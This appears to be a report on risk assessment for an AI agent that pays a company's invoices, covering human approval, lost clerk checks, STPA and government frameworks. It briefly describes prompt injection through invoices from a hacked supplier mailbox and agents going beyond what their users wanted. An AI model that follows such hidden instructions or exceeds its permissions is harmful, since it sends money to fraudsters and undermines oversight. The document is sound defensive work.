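A random sample is good at catching a repeated mistake. With the misread tax rule, the day's sample will include about ten of the affected invoices. But a single fraudulent payment has only a 5% chance of being included. Reviewing the large and unconfirmed payments is more likely to catch that fraud, but a misread rule that affects only small bills could go unnoticed for months. The company could do both with about 33 hours of review a day, a fifth of the time needed to review everything.

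### The case for a few approval steps

Most of the evidence against approval concerns people who answer many small requests with little information. A few well-placed approval steps could work much better. Suppose the selected 3% of payments account for 90% of the money the company could lose. Approvers who rush through all 5,000 payments and catch 15% of the errors might prevent 15% of the loss. If they instead spent ten minutes on each of the 150 selected payments and caught 60% of the errors, they would prevent 54% of the loss in less than a sixth of the time. These percentages are invented, but fewer and better reviews would still have the advantage if the percentages were quite different.

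Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says its automated check does not replace careful human review of those changes. In an earlier test, the automated check let through 17% of 52 real commands in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

For this to work, the designers have to decide when the agent must ask for approval. In tests, agents often failed to notice problems, and an agent won't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. An agent following an attacker's instructions has even less reason to ask. The payment software can apply the rule instead, by holding any payment above a set amount or to a new account, whether or not the agent sees a problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. At one level of autonomy, a person approves every material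 action and sees exactly what it will affect. At the next, the agent asks for help when it is uncertain, and the paper locates the risk at that level in the handoff.

Approvers also need evidence that did not pass through the agent. The request could show the original invoice beside the supplier's previous account number. The approver could type the account number from the invoice without seeing the agent's version, and the software could compare the two. For changed bank details, the form could require the name of the person the approver spoke to at the supplier. Each of these checks makes approving a little more like doing the work, so approval takes ten minutes.

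IMDA suggests a written justification for high-risk approvals. For ordinary ones, it prefers short requests that make the risk clear, rather than long logs. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which can read files without asking but needs approval to run shell commands. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and may ask again if a new version of an approved command looks riskier. The explanation helps someone who can't read the command, but that person can't tell whether the explanation is correct.

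An approver must also be able to refuse. If managers measure approvers by how quickly they clear the queue, or if a refusal means an argument with an impatient department, approvers will learn to say yes. Approval can't help if the approver has to apply the same wrong rule as the agent, as Michigan's fraud investigators may have had to.

### Whether approvers keep their skills

The invoice office's former clerks would be its best approvers because they know what each department buys and whom to phone. After a few years, their replacements may never have paid an invoice.

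Experienced people can lose skill as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they began using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of running a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

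The Government of Canada warns that employees who hand over decisions may become slower to notice when something is wrong, and it treats their skills as a precondition for meaningful oversight. It suggests that experts sometimes do the agent's tasks by hand. Comparing the results can test the experts as well as the agent, and may show that the people need retraining rather than the agent. In the office, processing ten invoices by hand would take each approver about 50 minutes a day. The practice also keeps people able to take over if the company had to switch the agent off. IMDA added this business continuity issue to its framework in 2026.

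### What governments ask for

Canada's guide calls for a review step whenever an agent's action changes something, such as by sending, approving or spending, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Taken literally, this rule covers nearly all of the office's 5,000 payments. The guide also tells departments to plan how much oversight they will need, how to staff it and how to deal with fatigue. A department that estimated these needs realistically might decide to give the agent less to do.

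IMDA also lists payments among the irreversible actions that should need approval, but it accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It wants organisations to train approvers in the agent's common failures and to audit the approvals themselves. An audit would track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals, how long they take to decide, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ markedly from everyone else's.

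Rejection rates and response times can suggest that an approver is rubber-stamping, but they can't settle the question. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But if 0.5% of payments contain errors, a perfect approver would reject only one in 200, and a careless approver who occasionally rejects payments at random might have the same rate. Response times are a little more informative, since nobody can compare an invoice with its order in two seconds, but an approver who takes two minutes may have spent that time doing something else.

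### A record that shows whether approval works

The company can learn more by planting errors and counting how many the approvers catch. Airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The company would add fake payments containing errors to the queue, and the payment software would cancel any that an approver accepted.

The planted errors should resemble the ones the company fears, such as a changed account, a duplicate of a paid bill, or goods that make no sense for the department that ordered them. The company should report the share caught for each type of error and each hour of the shift, because approvers could catch far fewer errors after the first 50 requests and an overall average might not show it. It should also count the good payments that approvers refused.

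A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share approvers catch. If they catch 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to between 65% and 83%. At one planted error per working day, reaching 100 would take about five months. A company that wants an answer before launch has to plant errors faster, which may make approvers more alert than usual and the measured rate too high.

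Alongside these results, the record should contain what each approver saw, whether they opened the invoice, how long they took and whether the decision later proved right. Hsu and colleagues would reject a firm's claim that a person controls an agent if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. But they list as open questions which log patterns show careful review and whether complacency tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also ask for labour protections and safeguards against using such measurements to punish people. An approver who fears punishment for every missed test may start refusing anything unfamiliar, including legitimate invoices from new suppliers.

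## Where the risk assessment should start

Phone calls, payment queues and planted errors all take staff time, so the company has to decide which risks justify them. It already has a risk register, which lists what can go wrong when the office pays invoices, how likely and how costly each loss is, what controls exist and who is responsible. The company could go through the register and update the entries the agent changes, or it could set the register aside, describe the process as the agent will run it, and assess that.

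### Updating the register

Updating the register has several advantages. It lists losses the company has actually had, so the company knows, for example, what paying a bill twice costs. Each risk has a named owner, who will still be responsible after the company deploys the agent. Managers can compare this year's risks with last year's, and the risks in invoicing with those in payroll. One risk manager could finish the update in a few days. Updating the register also fits the six agencies' advice to handle agents' security within existing frameworks.

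Suppose the risk register has an entry for fraud through changed bank details. The control is "clerk checks details against supplier database", and the recorded loss is $40,000 a year, from two payments of $20,000. The risk manager changes "clerk" to "agent", sees that the agent makes the same check, and leaves the loss figure unchanged.

But the figure was low because of the phone calls. If fraudsters try ten times a year and the clerks' calls stop eight of them, the register shows only the two that succeeded. For a check that nobody recorded:

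loss without the check = recorded loss ÷ share of cases the check misses

Here that is $40,000 ÷ 0.2, or $200,000 a year. The formula assumes that nothing else would have stopped the other eight, and that fraudsters won't try more often once they find out that nobody phones.

Suppose too that an ordinary mistake costs $100 on average. At the old volume, over 250 working days, the losses would be:

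| Loss a year | Clerks | Agent, by the updated register | Agent, as it will run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | $250,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Changed bank details | $40,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $290,000 | $165,000 | $325,000 |

With these invented amounts, the company would expect to save $125,000 a year but would actually lose $35,000 more than before. A good risk manager might discover the problem by talking to the clerks, but the register entry contains no prompt to do so.

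### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, distinguish between how managers and manuals describe work and how people actually do it. Conditions vary more than any procedure can cover, so people adjust. These adjustments usually make the work succeed, but sometimes cause it to fail. The clerks Suchman recorded in 1979 were making such adjustments when they worked out what had happened to a missing page.

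The risk register leaves out unwritten checks because its controls come from the manual. Its record of losses doesn't show these checks either, because the losses they prevent never happen.

IMDA recommends that agents follow written procedures, which makes them more predictable but also ties them more closely to the work as written. When employees protest by working to rule, they follow the manual to the letter, and the work slows down because the manual leaves out so much of what they normally do. An agent that follows the manual has the same gaps, but it may not slow down, so nobody notices them.

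People can also drift away from a good procedure. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imagined AI company whose staff use a coding agent. Among other methods, they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for hazards that build up through ordinary variation in how people work, even when no single control fails. They concluded that such variation can gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent. In the invoice office, a busy reviewer might start checking the agent's tax codes against the agent's own explanations instead of the tax rules. The records would still show that a review took place, although it was no longer independent.

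### Drafts that closed tickets

A description of the process also has to include what other software does in response to the agent. The Government of Canada gives the example of an agent designed only to write drafts and route cases. During a surge, it set off closures of service requests because the ticketing system automatically marks a request as resolved after some replies and routing actions, unless someone has prevented this.

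The agent drafted replies and the ticketing system applied its own rule, and neither malfunctioned. The risk comes from the connection between them, so someone updating a risk register would probably add "agent writes a wrong reply" and miss the closures. An employee who knew the system would presumably have kept the request open.

The team hadn't given the agent permission to change a request's status, but the agent could still trigger the ticketing system's rule, so the team also needed the automatic pause. The case is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens.

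The invoice office could have the same problem. If the accounting software holds payments to a supplier whose bank details are missing, it may release all of those payments when the agent saves an account number. The agent would then have paid several old bills by editing one record.

### Watching the clerks

The company has to study how the clerks run the process before they leave. An observer could sit with them and note every time they do something that isn't in the manual, such as phoning someone, opening an old invoice or putting a bill aside. The observer should also ask what prompted it. "The goods looked odd" is a start, but the company needs a reason specific enough to give to an agent, such as "that department never orders in December".

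Observation alone misses rare checks. If a clerk makes a certain check once in k invoices, then:

chance of not seeing it in N invoices = (1 − 1/k)ᴺ

An observer who spends ten days beside one clerk sees about 1,000 invoices. The observer has a 14% chance of missing a check that the clerk makes once in 500 invoices, and an 82% chance of missing one made once in 5,000. Rare checks may be the ones that stop the largest frauds, so the observer should also ask each clerk about the strangest invoices they remember and read old emails about invoices the office held back.

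People may follow the manual more closely while someone is watching. They also have little reason to help if they expect the agent to take their jobs, so the company may have to give them a reason, such as a future role confirming bank details. Some of what they reveal will be bad practice, such as approving a favourite supplier's bills without checking them. The list should include these habits too, because the company should know which ones it is glad to lose.

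### Drawing what the agent will do

The next task is to draw the agent's steps, with the tools it uses, what it can change, and where outsiders' text comes in.

| Step | Tool | What the agent can change | What outsiders can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Mailbox | It can send replies | Emails and invoices |
| Match | Purchase orders | Nothing | The invoice's description of the goods |
| Check bank details | Supplier database | Account numbers | A new account number |
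| Approve | Accounting software | The invoice's status | Notes copied from the invoice |
| Pay | Payment software | Money leaves the company | An account number saved earlier |

Most of the entry points for attackers are in the last column. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor follows untrusted data through the whole system. In the attack from a supplier's hacked mailbox, tracing the new account number would show that the agent's database check is worthless, because the fraudster supplied both of the numbers it compares. An assessor who looked only at the payment step would see a number from the company's own database and might consider it safe.

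For each thing the agent can change, the assessor should also ask the people who run the software what happens after it changes. Their answers would have revealed the ticket closures.

### What the agent keeps and what it loses

The company can now compare the two descriptions and mark each of the clerks' checks as kept, replaced or lost.

| What clerks do | With the agent | What the company could do |
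|---|---|---|
| Compare the price with the order | Kept | Nothing more |
| Remember a similar bill | Replaced by a search of past payments | Search by supplier, amount and goods |
| Phone about changed bank details | Lost | Block the payment until a person has phoned |
| Ask about odd goods | Lost | Have the department confirm unusual purchases |
| Notice a colleague's different tax figures | Lost | Compare tax figures with past invoices |
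| Wave through a favourite supplier's bills | Lost | Be glad of it |

"Replaced" is the easiest label to get wrong. A company might say that a search for duplicate invoice numbers has replaced a clerk's memory, but the search misses an old bill with a new number, which the clerk would have caught. The company should test each replacement on cases where the original check worked.

### Estimates, controls and results

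The assessor then needs to estimate volume, error rate, detection time and clustering. Some of these estimates will be guesses, so ranges are better than single figures. If a misread tax rule affects between 1% and 4% of invoices and someone notices after one to five days, the agent makes between 10 and 200 wrong payments at the old volume. Detection time adds more to that range than the share of invoices does, so the company would learn more from timing its staff in a drill than from counting tax categories more closely.

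IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions that the model might not follow. One of its examples is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the agreed limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers. This description comes from the company itself. Payroll is more predictable than invoices, but the invoice office could still set a daily ceiling based on the bills due that day.

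A short version of the results might look like this, with invented figures for the old volume:

| Risk | With clerks | Agent without new controls | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | $40,000 a year | $200,000 a year | A person phones before the software pays |
| Misread tax rule, found after five days | 20 wrong payments | 200 | Payments wait five days, and a reviewer samples each tax category |
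| Many errors in one day | Seldom more than 25 | Perhaps 55 | The same wait, with staff available for repairs |
| Instruction hidden in an invoice | Not in the register | Up to $2 million | At most $20,000 to unconfirmed accounts |
| Agent out of service | Not in the register | 1,000 unpaid bills a day | Two trained clerks pay the 200 most urgent |

The phone calls take a little over three hours a day, which costs about $33,000 a year at $40 an hour. If they stop nine of the ten frauds, the loss from changed bank details falls to $20,000. With the agent, ordinary mistakes, fraud and phone calls then cost $178,000 a year, compared with $290,000 for the clerks' mistakes and fraud. On these figures, the agent is the better choice once the company restores the check it would have lost.

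The results should go into the register, where each risk gets an owner and a date for review. Some risk will remain, and someone with the authority to accept it has to decide whether it is tolerable. If it isn't, the company can leave a step with people, for example by letting the agent prepare payments to new accounts but having a person release them.

### How STPA works

An assessor using the table of checks has to imagine any risks the clerks never had to deal with. STPA is a more systematic way to look for them, and engineers already use it in industries such as aviation, car making and rail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages, which follow a handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas.

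The analyst begins with the losses the people concerned want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A payment queued for an account the supplier doesn't control is a hazard, because the money will be lost unless someone intervenes. The opposite of each hazard is a constraint, which here is that no payment may go to such an account.

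In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure. A controller is any person, team, program or agent that gives commands. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. In the office, the finance manager sets the agent's instructions and limits, the agent tells the payment software to release a payment, and the software instructs the bank. The feedback is the bank's confirmation that the money left and, later, any complaints from suppliers.

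In the third stage, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. A hazard can arise if the controller doesn't take the action, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. In the final stage, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen.

An analyst can draw the control structure for both the clerks and the agent. The clerks' drawing has an extra line of feedback, the phone call in which the supplier confirms the account before the money leaves. In the agent's drawing, the bank's confirmation shows only that the money arrived somewhere. The agent learns that it paid the wrong company only if the supplier complains, which may take weeks.

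### Applying it to "release payment"

The losses here are money paid to someone the company doesn't owe and suppliers who don't get paid.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent can't read a supplier's layout and never releases the payment | The supplier stops deliveries |
| Wrongly given | The agent pays a changed account that nobody confirmed | A fraudster gets the money |
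| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the department reports that half the goods are missing | The company has to reclaim the money |
| Wrong duration | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | The company pays for nothing |

A single payment happens in an instant, so the last row applies only to repeated payments. Mylius also marks wrong duration as not applicable for one of his actions. The row about payments the agent never releases is useful because security assessments tend to focus on what an agent shouldn't do. An agent with very strict limits could prevent every fraud and still put a small supplier out of business by not paying it.

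The analyst then looks for causes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide prompts for this, organised by the parts of a control system. Applied to the changed account, their categories lead to questions like these:

| Part of the system | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The controller's rule | The instructions require a database check but no phone call |
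| The controller's picture of the situation | The database already contains the fraudster's number |
| The means of acting | The payment software accepts any account the agent submits |
| The feedback | The bank confirms the transfer but not who owns the account |
| Delay | The supplier complains only after 30 days |

Every part in this scenario works as designed. The agent follows its instructions, the database returns the number it holds, and the bank moves the money. Each row suggests a different control. The company could add the phone call, block changes to the database, make the payment software refuse unconfirmed accounts, or notify the supplier at its old address on the day of each change.

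### How far STPA has been tested on AI

STPA is well established in engineering, but its use on AI agents is recent, and most of the evidence comes from worked examples. Mylius applied it to a research agent in a scenario from another paper and found several unsafe versions of each control action. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated their prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They covered only a simple control system and excluded systems with several agents, among others.

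Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, FRAM and a related method, STECA, which looks for gaps in written plans, to an imagined AI company. The company already had many safeguards, including monitoring, restricted access and human review, but they found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective. One gap they found was a 30-minute delay in monitoring. In the invoice office at full volume, the agent would pay about 104 invoices in that time.

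They also noticed that the published rules they examined said who could expand an agent's use but not who could restrict it. A company can check for the same gap in an afternoon. For example, staff may know who can raise the agent's payment limit but not who can lower it outside office hours.

Carlucci and colleagues built their example from public documents, and they describe the findings as illustrations, not claims about any particular company. They acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. An invoice office could have two people do the analysis separately and compare the results, though both may overlook the same thing.

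The best evidence that STPA is useful in practice comes from work that did not involve AI agents. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Google reported that an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement after the incidents, when it is easier to see what an analysis would have caught.

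### What three frameworks ask an assessor to do

Public guidance differs mainly on what an assessor should look at first. The six agencies want organisations to use threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might proceed, and to classify each of the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Besides STPA, they recommend its security version, STPA-Sec, and a related method for investigating incidents, CAST.

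IMDA begins with the agent's proposed use. The assessor weighs factors that affect impact and likelihood, sets limits, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA accepts that the answer may be fixed software instead of an agent.

A third approach, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, is closer to a catalogue. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists what an agent may be able to do, such as run code, search the internet or carry out business transactions. It links each capability to risks, and each risk to recommended controls. The assessor scores every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then deals with those above a threshold. In an example with an agent that researches topics online, 38 risks applied, and the 10 that scored above the threshold called for 17 controls.

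| | Six agencies | IMDA | GovTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks first at | Threats and the existing security model | The proposed use | The agent's capabilities |
| Main task | Classify actions and analyse the whole system | Weigh factors, set limits, judge what risk remains | Look up risks, score them, adopt controls |
| Strength for the office | Finds risks that arise between parts | Asks whether an agent is suitable | Quick, and the same for every agent |
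| Weakness for the office | Takes expertise | Leaves much to judgement | May drop rare, costly losses |

The last weakness depends on the threshold. In the research example, a risk had to score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood to be kept. A fraud that could ruin the company but happens once in ten years might score 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, so the assessor would set it aside. A company can choose a lower threshold, as Khoo and colleagues did in a second example with a coding agent, where 25 of 48 risks remained. For payments, it would be safer to keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely.

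None of the three starts with what employees do now. GovTech's framework requires every risk to originate in the agent's components, design or capabilities, which leaves out the risk from a phone call that nobody makes any more. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which would exclude a risk that only the office's clerks know about. The Government of Canada comes closer by telling departments to map the process in detail, though mainly so that they understand the legal and policy limits.

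The catalogue is still useful for risks that watching clerks would never reveal, such as leaks of the credentials an agent uses for transactions and failures that go unnoticed because monitoring is poor. Khoo and colleagues say they have not yet tested the framework empirically. An office could use the catalogue as a checklist for the agent, and observe the clerks to learn what the company would lose when they leave.

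### When to assess again

A risk assessment describes the agent as it is on one date. The Government of Canada calls for a new assessment when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the relevant law or policy changes. IMDA also calls for one when the model is updated, the business changes, the agent behaves unusually or its performance declines.

Neither list mentions volume by name, although IMDA's business changes might include it. If the office goes from 1,000 invoices a day to 5,000, the agent keeps the same model, tools and permissions, but a misread tax rule now causes 1,000 wrong payments in five days instead of 200. The company could set the following triggers:

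| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or new version | The test on old invoices, planted errors and attacks |
| New tool or data source | The drawing, including where outsiders' text can go |
| New permission | The STPA questions for each new action |
| Volume up by a fifth | The estimates of wrong payments, review hours and repair time |
| New instructions or tax rules | The test on invoices that the change affects |
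| A key employee leaves | The list of who makes each phone call and who can stop the agent |

An AI supplier may update a model without the company asking, so the contract should require notice. Otherwise the company may only learn of the update when the agent starts making different mistakes.

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a full one for material changes, such as a new model. This saves work, but the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. Rewording one sentence about tax could make the agent misread 4% of invoices, while a new model might handle them all as before. The company should base the depth of the review on how many payments a change could affect and whether the company could reverse those payments.

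### Agents that take different paths

An agent can take a different route every time, even with identical prompts, so drawing a map may seem pointless. If the office's agent has five tools and makes 20 calls for an invoice, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences, too many for anyone to assess.

The assessor doesn't need to predict the agent's sequence of steps, because money leaves the company only through the payment software, and account numbers change only in the supplier database. If the payment software rejects unconfirmed accounts, it does so whatever steps the agent took. The map should show what the agent can do and what must be true before each action.

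The company can also remove some of the variation by building required sequences into the workflow, which IMDA considers more reliable than telling the agent to follow them. IMDA also recommends running the same tests many times and with small changes, to reveal unlikely behaviour. But to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs, the company needs about 3,000 runs. Tests are therefore useful for estimating common errors, but blocking particular actions is a better way to guard against rare and expensive ones.

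The objection is much stronger for an agent that controls a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, or that writes and runs its own code, because it can do nearly anything a person at that computer could do. The assessor then learns very little from a list of tools, and the map can show only what the agent's account has permission to reach. If that includes payments and the supplier database, the company should narrow the access before making a more detailed map.

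### Is it worth the cost?

Khoo and colleagues argue that in-depth, customised assessments of every agent are unsustainable in the long run. They are probably right about large organisations with hundreds of agents. For an agent that summarises meeting notes for the people who attended, a new line in the register would be enough, without an observer, a control structure or a table of unsafe actions.

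Companies can start by sorting their agents into levels. IMDA describes how MSD, a pharmaceutical company, uses five levels based on factors such as what an agent can do and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle need an established impact assessment, and those at the top need an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. But someone has to sort an agent before anyone has studied it. The agent that set off ticket closures would have looked safe because it only wrote drafts. A sorting form should therefore include questions about what other software does with the agent's output and whether the people who used to do the work made checks that nobody wrote down.

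The full assessment isn't expensive for the invoice office. If an observer spends 75 hours with the clerks, interviews take 40 hours of staff time, and the drawing and analysis take another 60, the assessment costs $7,000 at $40 an hour. In the example, it reveals a check whose loss would cost the company $160,000 a year. A $7,000 assessment would not be worthwhile for a task whose mistakes cost $2,000 in a bad year.

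Mylius also points out that analysts using STPA can start with the most serious losses and get results from a modest effort. The office could begin with two actions, releasing a payment and changing a supplier's bank details, and leave the agent's replies to suppliers for later. He also suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, which would make it cheaper. The clerks should then check the result, because a model may miss the same risks in the analysis that it misses when it pays the invoices.
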